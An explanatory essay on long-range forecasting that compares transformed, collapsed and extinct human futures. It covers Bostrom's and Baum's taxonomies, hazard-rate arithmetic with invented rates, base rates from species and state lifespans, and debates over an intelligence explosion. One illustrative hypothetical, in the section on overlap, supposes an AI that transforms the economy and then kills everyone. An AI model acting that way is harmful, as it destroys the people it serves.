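# How forecasters weigh a transformed human future against collapse or extinction

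## What counts as a transformed future, a collapse and an extinction

Forecasts of the long-term human future mainly consider two kinds of outcome. New technology could change how people live at least as deeply as farming or industry did, or a disaster could cause global civilisation to collapse or humans to go extinct. Philosophers, economists, AI researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public have estimated the probability of one or both, over horizons from a few decades to many millennia. Their estimates help in judging how much probability to give each outcome a century or more ahead.

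Forecasts vary a great deal, partly because forecasters define the same words differently. One forecaster uses "catastrophe" for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, while another uses it only for one that kills everyone.

A probability of this kind is a credence, or degree of belief, because there is no sample of civilisations from which to measure a frequency. Someone whose credence in extinction by 2100 is 10% considers it as likely as drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten. Credences must sum to 100% over a set of outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility. It is reasonable to worry that such numbers mean little over centuries. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) argues that predictability comes in degrees, and that anyone who can rule out one scenario, or show that one spread of probabilities is less reasonable than another,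 can already predict the future to some extent. Predictability also doesn't always decline as we look further ahead. A traveller's position an hour into a journey may be hard to predict, while her arrival after five hours is close to certain.

### Two maps of the possibilities

Bostrom sorts possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He counts a future as extinction only if humanity dies out without any meaningful replacement within a set period, which he puts at a hundred thousand years for definiteness. If humanity disappears by turning into something else, he counts that as posthumanity. Recurrent collapse is an unending cycle in which advanced civilisation falls, regrows and falls again. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation that arises, including those that foresaw it, yet never strong enough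 to wipe out the species. On a plateau, technology either stays near its present level permanently or advances somewhat further without fundamentally changing the human condition.

A posthuman condition, in Bostrom's usage, has at least one of these features:

- a population above one trillion
- a life expectancy above 500 years
- cognitive capacities, in a large fraction of the population, more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum
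- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time
- human psychological suffering so reduced that it seldom occurs
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these

The list does not require anyone to alter human biology, since a trillion ordinary people spread over many planets would qualify. Bostrom admits that the definition is vague and arbitrary, and the last item makes it more so, because people who accept the list can still disagree about whether a future world meets it. The specific items set a high bar. A world where everybody lives to 120 and machines do most of the work meets none of them, and whether it meets the last item is a matter of judgment.

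In a shorter article, also called *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom asks more loosely which developments would change the human condition at least as profoundly as language, agriculture and perhaps the industrial revolution did. Most forecasters use "transformation" in a similar sense, to mean a technology-driven change, good or bad, at least as deep as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The world of 120-year lives and idle workers would much more plausibly count as transformed than as posthuman.

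*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Seth Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) instead classifies futures by the path civilisation takes over time. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is now. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs in fields such as nanotechnology, biotechnology or AI put it on a fundamentally different course. On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth into the reachable parts of the cosmos.

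The two classifications differ in ways that matter when comparing figures. Baum and colleagues' catastrophe class is far wider than Bostrom's extinction, since it includes disasters from which the survivors recover completely. They define "human civilization" as any civilisation that traces back to the current human population, even if robots run it, so a future in which machines peacefully replace humans counts as human civilisation continuing. Their status quo is loosely bounded because it could mean a constant state, constant trends, or constant change in the trends, and they concede that today's trends, compounded over centuries, would probably produce something very unlike the present. Bostrom and Baum's group agree that anything like the present is unlikely to last over very long horizons, but the status quo is a much more plausible outcome in a forecast for 2100.

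### Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe

Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans with no successor. Forecasters need a threshold for "nearly all", and the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that ran in 2022, set it at a population below 5,000.

What counts as extinction also depends on what "human" means. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, finds no clear agreement on what people mean by humanity when they discuss its extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers *Homo sapiens* giving way to a descendant species or to machines it had built. The species would be gone, but from an impartial point of view this need not be terrible, provided the successors had the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Greaves also points out that humanity will certainly end some day, at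 the latest with the heat death of the universe, so people have reason to fear only an early end. Her best definition along these lines is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

Civilisational collapse is the breakdown of global civilisation with human survivors. It has no precedent. Bostrom notes that every recorded collapse was local and that other advanced societies carried on. He thinks an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would probably not cause extinction, and that humanity would survive even a plague that killed everyone it infected if some groups quarantined themselves in time. Unlike extinction, collapse leaves a chance of recovery. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would leave survivors but permanently prevent rebuilding. Baum and colleagues are less confident. They expect survivors to keep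 or regain agriculture, helped by crops that farmers have improved over thousands of years. They worry more about industry, because it arose independently only once, in Britain, perhaps through a lucky combination of circumstances. People have also already burned the cheapest fossil fuels. But survivors would still have wind and rivers for energy, and a great deal of usable metal in the ruins of cities.

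In one tentative sketch, lost industry is roughly as likely to return as not. A single historical case is weak evidence, but the sketch is reason enough not to count every collapse as a temporary setback.

The term *existential catastrophe* covers extinction and any other event that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, names three forms: a world without humans, a world that has lost civilisation and cannot regain it, and a world with civilisation intact but locked into a terrible form. Ord does not mean to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*, as he explains in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis's *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Greaves gives examples that people could survive, such as a totalitarian regime with permanent control of the whole world, or climate change that permanently reduces the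 number of people Earth can support. She also allows that humans could die out without an existential catastrophe, if the AI that displaced them went on to create great numbers of beings with good lives.

Permanence is hard for a forecaster to judge. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, nobody living under a seemingly unshakeable world dictatorship can be sure that one has happened, since the regime might still fall. Greaves notes that under this definition even helping somebody across a road would count, if it changed which people were later born and so led to a lasting tyranny. She leans towards a definition by loss of *expected* value, which depends on the evidence and not on how things turn out. Extinction raises no such doubt because it cannot be reversed, though nobody would be left to score the forecast.

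### Where transformation and catastrophe overlap

A transformed future need not be a good one. Baum and colleagues note that atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology that would assemble materials atom by atom, could supply both clean energy and weapons. They also describe trajectories of negative value, in which a small group in control of powerful technology, or the technology itself, makes life on the whole worse than unconsciousness. Bostrom, whose graphs have technological development on the vertical axis, warns that "up" is not necessarily "better". Someone can expect the world of 2200 to be unrecognisable without expecting it to be better, so survey questions about how good or bad the future will be measure something different from questions about how much will change.

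The two categories can also overlap. Baum's group say that some scenarios belong in several of their classes, since a technological breakthrough could lead to catastrophe or to expansion into space. Suppose AI takes over scientific research, the economy doubles every year, most diseases disappear, and a decade later the AI kills everyone. A forecaster who predicted transformation and one who predicted extinction would both have been right.

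The invented figures below show how much this can matter. They are one forecaster's credences when looking a hundred years ahead, where "catastrophe" means extinction or a collapse without recovery.

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| No transformation | 38% | 2% | 40% |
| Total | 88% | 12% | 100% |

How much likelier she thinks transformation is than catastrophe depends on how the overlapping 10% is counted, even though her beliefs stay the same. If it counts as both, the ratio is 60 to 12, or 5 to 1. If it counts only as catastrophe, the ratio is 50 to 12, or about 4 to 1. If it counts only as transformation, the ratio is 60 to 2, or 30 to 1.

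The 5 to 1 figure is useful for knowing which events to expect during the century, and the 4 to 1 figure for knowing how the century ends. The 30 to 1 figure is useful for neither, but a writer can easily produce it by accident, for instance by comparing a forecast of AI-driven transformation with a forecast of extinction from nuclear war and pandemics alone.

If the forecaster published only her totals, 60% for transformation and 12% for catastrophe, a reader could work out only that the overlap is between zero and 12%. The probability of survived transformation could then be anywhere from 48% to 60%. Publishing only the 5 to 1 ratio would give the reader even less information. Credences of 5% in transformation and 1% in catastrophe have the same ratio, but they leave at least 94% for a world with neither.

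### Date, condition and threshold

Three questions are worth putting to any published figure: by what date, conditional on what, and with what threshold?

A date is essential because a later date can only raise the credence that extinction has happened by then. The date is easily lost or changed when an estimate is repeated. Bostrom's two articles of 2009 both report his earlier judgement that a credence below 25% in existential disaster would be misguided. The longer article gives no time limit, while the shorter one applies the figure to this century, which is a much stronger claim. The date can also move a scenario from one cell of the table to another. Suppose the forecaster's whole 10% consists of futures in which transformation comes around 2060 and catastrophe around 2110. A question that stops at 2100 would count all of them as survived transformation.

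The conditions attached to a forecast are easier to miss. Bostrom's shorter article discusses the posthuman future on the assumption that humanity avoids existential disaster, so readers can learn little from it about how likely that future is overall. In the invented example, the probability of transformation is 60% overall and about 57% given no catastrophe (50 out of 88). The probability of catastrophe is 12% overall, about 17% given transformation (10 out of 60), and 5% without it (2 out of 40). All five figures describe the same beliefs, but a headline comparing the 57% with the 17% would be misleading because the two figures depend on different conditions.

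The 2022 tournament shows how much the choice of threshold can change a forecast. It put the same questions to specialists and to superforecasters, people with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind it, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the team asked separately about extinction and about "catastrophic risk", the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, a ninefold difference. Other studies use different thresholds, and the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition.

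The threshold for transformation can change the ratio just as much. A person could, without contradiction, give a 70% probability to a change as deep as industrialisation by 2100 and 10% to a life expectancy above 500 years by then. If they also give 5% to extinction, the ratio of transformation to extinction is 14 to 1 under the first definition and 2 to 1 under the second.

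## The argument that long time horizons leave little room for continuity

A forecaster who looks only as far as 2100 may leave a good deal of probability for a world with neither a transformation nor a catastrophe. Bostrom argues that this gets harder to justify as the horizon gets longer. Of his four families of futures, extinction and posthumanity gain probability over time, while recurrent collapse and plateau lose it. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

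1. Among all possible levels of technological development, the levels at which human life stays broadly as people know it form a narrow band.
2. Extinction is permanent, so its cumulative probability can only rise.
3. The probability that humanity has at some point reached a posthuman condition can also only rise.
4. Recurrent collapse and plateau both require civilisation to stay inside the narrow band the whole time. If each period brings some chance of breaking out, upwards or downwards, and that chance does not shrink to zero fast enough, civilisation will eventually break out with probability one.
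5. Over a long enough period, then, nearly all the probability goes to extinction or posthumanity.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. To show the scale, Bostrom compresses the history of the Earth into a single year. *Homo sapiens* then appears less than 12 minutes before the end, farming a little over a minute before, and the Industrial Revolution less than two seconds before. He thinks a plateau could last somewhat longer than a cycle of collapses, because only a plateau is compatible with complete stasis.

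### Why technology would not simply stop

The fourth step would fail if technology came to a natural halt. Bostrom responds with his Technological Completion Conjecture: unless research and development effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour determines where the piles rise first, but the whole box fills if you keep pouring. Funding likewise affects which capabilities come early, and the neglected ones come later, once better instruments and understanding have made them easy to obtain.

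Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach even with unlimited effort, or it might depend on a technology that nobody ever develops. He also points out that a society might not use a capability it has. It could learn how to stop ageing and then forbid it, so the conjecture alone does not guarantee a posthuman future. But any one of many capabilities would be enough to bring one about. For example, people who kept the yearly death risk of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average, which is past Bostrom's threshold of 500. To stay in the band, humanity would have to turn down every such capability permanently.

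A permanent plateau therefore needs a cause, and Bostrom considers three. The first is that the laws of physics might rule out anything far beyond the present. He replies that the known laws appear to permit posthuman forms of organisation, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to building them.

A posthuman condition might instead be possible but too difficult to reach. If the difficulty is only a long series of feasible steps, it will delay humanity but not stop it. A real barrier would have to be something like the need to build an enormously complex machine that tolerates no errors and that engineers cannot develop by trial and error or test in parts. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that safety mechanisms can backfire by making a system more complex, and Jaron Lanier has argued that software development has hit a complexity barrier. Bostrom answers that a barrier would have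 to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI.

Finally, humanity might choose to stop developing technology. Enough people would have to want this, and the ban would have to bind every country and underground movement for tens of thousands of years. Enforcement also could not itself transform human life, because a world that halted technological development through mind control or total surveillance might already count as posthuman.

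These replies are much stronger over ten thousand years than over one hundred, because a long series of feasible steps could easily take a century. Bostrom similarly asks sceptics whether they doubt that a technology is feasible or only that it will come soon.

Baum and colleagues also doubt that the status quo will last. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and major extinction events have been frequent enough that today's civilisation would be unlikely to survive another billion. Neither fact matters much for the next thousand years, but Baum and colleagues also point out that technology and society are changing rapidly, and that farming and industry have already changed the human condition profoundly. They concede that radical breakthroughs may prove elusive and that they may be underestimating how long the status quo will last. But they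 think overestimating its durability is at least as easy, because everyone who judges it is living in it.

### Two competing hazards

Hazard rates make the argument more precise. A hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a civilisation that is neither transformed nor extinct faces constant hazard rates *t* of transformation and *e* of extinction. Suppose also that both outcomes are absorbing, meaning that a civilisation never leaves either one after entering it.

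In any short interval, the chance of transformation is proportional to *t* and the chance of extinction is proportional to *e*. So whenever the civilisation does leave the middle, the chance that it leaves by transformation is *t*/(*t* + *e*). The chance that it is still in the middle after *T* years is exp(−(*t* + *e*)*T*), which falls towards zero. Putting these together, the chance that transformation has come first by year *T* is

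*t*/(*t* + *e*) × [1 − exp(−(*t* + *e*)*T*)].

The formula for extinction is the same, but with *e* in the numerator. Suppose *t* is 0.5% a year and *e* is 0.1% a year. These rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Horizon | Still in the middle | Transformation first | Extinction first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 55% | 38% | 8% |
| 1,000 years | 0.2% | 83% | 17% |
| No limit | 0% | 83% | 17% |

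(The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The middle outcome is still the most likely of the three after a century, but its probability is close to zero after a thousand years. Transformation is five times as likely as extinction at every horizon, because time affects only how much probability has left the middle.

Now suppose that 20% of transformations soon end in catastrophe. The 83% chance of transformation then splits into about 67% that humanity survives and 17% that it does not. Adding this 17% to the original 17% gives about a 33% chance of catastrophe, so a good ending is twice as likely as a bad one. If *q* is the share of transformations that end in catastrophe, the ratio of good to bad endings is *t*(1 − *q*) to *e* + *tq*. In this example, the two endings are equally likely when *q* is 40%.

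Even if *e* were zero, a *q* of 20% would keep the ratio from exceeding 4 to 1. A forecaster who already expects transformation to come well before any other disaster will therefore learn more from thinking about how transformations turn out than from refining the date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how fast to develop AI, distinguishes "state hazard" from "step hazard". State hazard is the risk per month of operating AI at a given level of capability, so it builds up with time spent at that level. Step hazard is the risk per unit of capability gained, and it does not depend on speed. In the worked example, *e* resembles a state hazard and *q* a step hazard, so arriving sooner reduces exposure to the first but not the second.

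### A temporary period of high risk

Hazards can change over time. The general rule is to add up the hazard over time to get a cumulative hazard *H*, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* does for AI catastrophe. The probability that the event happens is then 1 − exp(−*H*). If the hazard falls fast enough, *H* stays finite even over an unlimited future, and the event may never happen.

Many people who consider present risks high also consider them temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some learn to limit its use and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Bostrom gives several reasons why the next few centuries could be such a period. Superintelligent planning might protect any civilisation that survived the creation of superintelligence. Self-sustaining colonies on other planets would make it harder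 for one disaster to kill everybody. And if humanity develops most of the dangerous technologies within a few centuries, any of them that were going to cause an existential disaster would have done so by then.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows that how long humanity can expect to survive depends heavily on whether risk falls. With a constant risk *r* per century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4 when *r* is 20% and 999 when it is 0.1%. If the risk is 20% for three centuries and 0.1% after that, humanity has a 51% chance of surviving the first three, and his formula gives about 513 expected centuries.

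Thorstad himself thinks the evidence for a time of perils is weak. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he considers the best argument for it to be a model in which risk rises and then falls. But the model treats consumption as the source of risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. It also assumes that extra labour spent on safety will be enough to control them. Even if the model is right about what an ideal society would do, real societies may behave differently.

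In the worked example, suppose that *e* drops to a hundredth of its value after 200 years while *t* stays the same. The eventual split moves from 83% against 17% to 88% against 12%, or about 7.5 to 1. The gain is modest because continuity has probably already ended by the time *e* drops.

The hazard could also rise. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which a number of actors each have the means to end it. If a constant number of actors would give it an even chance of lasting 600 years, 1% annual growth in their number cuts that to about 190 years. If *e* in the worked example starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% a year, the eventual split becomes 59% for transformation and 41% for catastrophe. If 20% of transformations also end badly, catastrophe becomes slightly likelier than a good outcome.

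If superintelligence is what makes civilisation safe, as one of Bostrom's reasons holds, humanity can reach safety only by going through the transformation, with whatever risk that carries. This is a reason to expect a posthuman civilisation to last once it exists, but it does not lower *e* in the middle or affect *q*.

### When collapse is only a delay

The same calculation can include collapse. Suppose civilisation also collapses at a rate of 0.2% a year, always recovers after a thousand years, and can neither transform nor die out while collapsed. After each recovery it faces the same chances of transformation and extinction as before, so the eventual split is still 83% to 17%. The collapses add about 330 years to the average wait for one or the other.

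If half of all collapses are permanent, they add 0.1 percentage points to the annual hazard of catastrophe, and the eventual split becomes 71% to 29%.

A recovery could also take far longer than a thousand years. Baum and colleagues expect survivors to keep or regain farming, but note that it first arose during an unusually stable warm period. Such periods occur about once every 100,000 years and last roughly 15,000. Based on the last three, perhaps one in three is suitable for inventing agriculture, though they stress that three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. A large population spread over several continents might survive a wait of that length. They think a small group on remote islands is unlikely to avoid a fatal disaster for thousands of years, so a long delay would probably end in its extinction.

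### Ways for the middle to last

Bostrom's fourth step allows for an exception if the chance of breaking out shrinks to zero quickly enough. *Survival Strategies* (2008) works through the mathematics for anything that faces a yearly risk. The probability of surviving forever is zero if the risk is constant, however small, but positive if the risk falls by a constant proportion each year. If each year's hazard rate is 60% of the previous year's, surviving forever is as likely as surviving two and a half years at the initial rate.

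If both *t* and *e* in the worked example halve every century, 42% of the probability stays in the middle forever, 48% goes to transformation and 10% goes to extinction. The ratio between the two extremes is still about 5 to 1, but Bostrom's conclusion about the middle no longer holds.

An intermediate possibility is that the hazard falls in inverse proportion to age. Lindy's law is the observation that things that do not wear out, such as technologies, tend to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that if expected remaining life is proportional to age, the chance of survival follows a power law, which falls much more slowly than an exponential. Suppose industrial civilisation is 250 years old and can expect to last another 250 in its present form. Its chance of lasting another century is then 51%, close to the 55%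 in the table, and its chance of lasting another thousand years is 4%, compared with about 0.2% in the table. Continuity still becomes very unlikely eventually, but a forecaster looking one or two thousand years ahead could no longer ignore it.

The hazard of transformation seems unlikely to fall so quickly on its own, since knowledge accumulates and each discovery tends to make others easier. A stable world regime could make it fall. Bostrom observes in his shorter essay that, in the past, a country that stopped its own growth would fall behind its rivals, who could then invade it or force it to reform. A "singleton", his term for a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level, would have no outside rivals, and new surveillance technology might protect it from revolt.

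If such a regime takes over at a rate of 0.05% a year and freezes development permanently, the eventual split is 77% transformation, 15% extinction and 8% frozen. The 8% could count as part of the middle or, if the regime is bad enough, as existential catastrophe. Counting it as catastrophe lowers the ratio of transformation to catastrophe from 5:1 to about 3.3:1.

The argument has another weakness in how it treats posthumanity. As Bostrom acknowledges, the probability that humanity has *ever reached* a posthuman condition can only rise, but the probability that it is *in* one can fall. Suppose that, in the worked example, a posthuman civilisation reverts to the middle at a rate of just 0.01% a year. Each return exposes it to the risk of extinction again. Extinction is then the only permanent outcome, so its probability tends to 100%, although it occurs on average about 61,000 years after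 the first transformation. Bostrom suggests that the chance of reversion would decline over time, for the same reasons that the risk of extinction might. If it declines fast enough, posthumanity can last. The 83% in the bottom row of the table therefore depends on a posthuman civilisation becoming extremely secure.

### If rapid self-improvement fails

Many people who expect a transformation soon think AI will bring it about by improving itself. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

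Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt the hypothesis. He argues that the claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and only huge increases in spending and staff kept progress going. A single bottleneck can limit overall progress. For example, speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm makes the whole at most ten times faster. Energy, materials and the laws of physics also set limits. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains on tasks such as chess, protein folding and weather prediction.

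The argument about linear gains depends heavily on the scale used. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds of beating a given player. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that showed consistent exponential growth. Since then, the length of computer tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. Ord cautions that even an infinite score on this measure would show only perfect reliability on a fairly narrow range of tasks.

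Diminishing returns are a more serious obstacle. Economists often assume that an AI system's capability *A* improves at a rate proportional to *A* raised to some power. A power of 1 gives exponential growth, while a higher power gives explosive growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date. When AI does the research, one common model puts the power at 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is therefore explosive only if λ is greater than β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the returns to software research may be high enough, but that the evidence is inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar threshold for overcoming diminishing returns. AI systems already help to build their successors, but *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026)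 notes that gains over a few generations do not necessarily lead to sustained acceleration.

Ord adds a constraint that these models leave out. Each round of improvement takes some time, which he calls the generation time, and capability cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He thinks this very unlikely. He finds it more plausible that growth in capability would accelerate for a period, become very fast but steady exponential growth, and then level off, perhaps well short of the limits of intelligence. The process could still be fast and dangerous. If AI made research only ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

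Bostrom's long-horizon argument would still hold without rapid self-improvement, because he allows for either a gradual or a sudden climb to posthumanity. But if *t* in the worked example is 0.1% a year instead of 0.5%, the chance of still being in the middle after a century rises from 55% to 82%, and the eventual split becomes even. Slower progress would probably reduce *e* and *q* too, though. Thorstad argues that a slower pace weakens the case for an AI catastrophe, because competitors would have more time to challenge any one system and people would have more time to learn and react. If *t* and *e* both fall to a fifth of their original values, the ratio stays at 5 to 1 and the middle lasts five times as long.

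### Why the ratio remains open

In the simple model, the sum of the two hazards determines how quickly the probability of continuity falls, while their ratio determines how likely extinction is relative to transformation. Bostrom's argument concerns the sum. If the two rates were swapped, so that extinction had a hazard of 0.5% a year and transformation 0.1%, the probability of continuity would fall just as fast. All five steps of the argument would still hold, but extinction would be five times as likely as transformation.

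The Technological Completion Conjecture supports the view that *t* stays above zero for as long as research continues, but it gives no value for *t* and no information about *e* or *q*. Someone who accepts the whole argument has good reason to give the middle a low weight over thousands of years, but much weaker reason to do so for 2100. To divide the remaining probability between transformation and catastrophe, they need separate evidence about how soon each is likely to happen and how often transformation leads to catastrophe.

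## Evidence from the past: species, fallen societies and economic growth

The simplest way to estimate how likely an event is per century is to count how often similar events have happened before. The frequency within a chosen class of past cases is called a base rate. Base rates are useful because people who know a case well tend to focus on its details and forget how similar cases turned out.

Humanity belongs to many classes, though, and forecasts based on them differ widely. *Homo sapiens* is a vertebrate species, and *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 vertebrate species per century, or 0.02%. But about 543 of the 29,400 species in that study have disappeared since 1900, a rate of roughly 1.5% per century, which is more than seventy times the background rate. Neither rate is a good guide to human extinction.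 The background rate leaves out the effects of industry, while the modern rate mostly counts species that human expansion destroyed, and humans face no comparable competitor.

### What long survival shows about natural extinction

The length of time humans have survived rules out some extinction rates, even though there are no past human extinctions to count. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume a constant hazard rate μ from natural causes. The probability of surviving *t* years is then e^(−μ*t*), so they can calculate how likely humanity's survival to date would have been under each value of μ.

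Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the three authors treat any higher rate as almost certainly wrong. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10%, so they rule out higher rates with only modest confidence. If the count starts with the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the upper limit by the same 10% standard is 1 in 870,000 a year.

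These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. Someone who first treated all rates as equally plausible, and then learned only that humans had lasted 200,000 years, would have an average estimate of 1 in 200,000 a year.

The table converts several comparison classes into a chance of extinction per century. The figures for mammals come from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which puts the lifespan of a typical mammalian species at one to two million years. The last row applies Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' formula, with the 10% standard, to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons.

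| Comparison class | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years of survival | below 0.12% |
| Genus *Homo*, two million years of survival | below 0.012% |
| Hominin species, median lifespan 970,000 years | about 0.007% |
| Typical mammalian species | 0.005% to 0.01% |
| Vertebrate species since 1900 | about 1.5% |
| *Homo sapiens* since 1945 | below 94% |

The first four rows agree well. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, argue that the usual benchmark of one extinction per million species per year is substantially too high, which would make the natural rate even lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also check their ceiling against known hazards. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years, and the lava floods that geologists link to mass extinctions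 occur every 20 to 30 million years. One estimate, that supervolcanoes erupt every 17,000 years, exceeds the ceiling. But the largest eruption of the past two million years happened only 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

Forecasters should therefore assign very little probability to extinction from natural causes. The worked example of competing hazards used an invented extinction rate of 0.1% a year, almost ninety times the 1-in-87,000 ceiling on the natural rate. A forecaster who estimates a rate that high would have to attribute nearly all of it to human activity. If natural causes were the only danger and transformation kept its 0.5% annual hazard from that example, transformation would be more than 400 times as likely as extinction.

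The last row shows why this reassurance doesn't extend to new dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' method covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Eighty-one years of surviving nuclear weapons is too short a record to rule out even a very high rate of extinction from them, and the record for engineered pathogens and advanced AI is shorter still. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that man-made risks are much larger than natural ones. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in that year alone was more than four times their most cautious upper limit for natural risk. They acknowledge that this reasoning is far more speculative than the rest of their paper.

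Natural risks that modern life makes worse, such as diseases that travel now spreads faster, are an intermediate case. But anyone who claims that natural diseases now have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14, or by as much as 870 on the tightest ceiling. A general reason to give extinction a lower probability than other disasters is that, as *Extinction of the human species* notes, the catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments people inhabit, and humanity would have to fail to respond adequately.

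### How long states last

Collapse has many more precedents, because states often end. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) examined them with survival analysis, which demographers use to study human deaths. The method calculates what fraction of those that reach a given age end soon afterwards. In humans, the risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years. The team, which included the societal collapse researcher Luke Kemp, looked for a similar rise in risk with age in 324 premodern states spanning five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

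Researchers found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some states to persist for millennia. This differs from Lindy's law, under which things become safer the longer they have lasted.

The pattern also suggests that shocks are only part of the explanation, since droughts, earthquakes and invasions strike young and old states alike. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, describes them as triggers whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. Marten Scheffer, the lead author, thinks modern societies are exposed to some of the same mechanisms. According to the University of Exeter, he names perceived unfairness and scarcity, which climatic extremes can make worse. Some past societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves.

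These results are hard to convert into a probability of global collapse. The end of a state is much milder than the collapse of a civilisation, because a coup or a conquest can end a state while its farmers go on farming under new rulers. Every recorded collapse was also local, so intact societies could later trade with the survivors, teach them or settle among them.

Suppose a forecaster nevertheless treats the past 5,000 years as a record of survival without a global collapse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' formula, again with the 10% standard, then puts the risk of one at no more than about 4.5% per century. But for most of that time there was no global civilisation to collapse. If the record starts with industrial civilisation, about 250 years ago, the ceiling rises to 60%, which is nearly useless. Global trade could also raise or lower the risk, because it lets one region rescue another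 but also lets a failure spread.

State lifespans therefore do little to settle how likely transformation is relative to catastrophe, but they are more informative about whether the world could avoid both. A world regime that kept technology frozen would have to last for tens of thousands of years, and very few states have lasted even a tenth as long. The comparison is imperfect because such a regime would have no outside rivals, but it still gives some reason to think permanent continuity is less likely, and both transformation and catastrophe more likely.

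### Growth as a precedent for transformation

The obvious precedents for transformation are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two cases are too few for a good base rate, so economists have looked for a pattern in economic growth before and after them.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past world population. They found that the growth rate had risen as population grew. If this continued, population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. According to Shendruk (2026), *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula implied a doubling time of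 about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

Von Foerster's formula fitted two thousand years of population data but went wrong within about 35 years. It was fairly accurate until about 1993, then failed badly because people chose to have fewer children, which nobody could have predicted from the curve itself.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson tried a different description. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he models two million years of world economic output as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. His preferred version has three:

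| Growth mode | Start of dominance | Time for output to double | Doublings while dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | about AD 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson models the industrial revolution as a very gradual change, in which the new form of growth overtakes the old one only around 2020.

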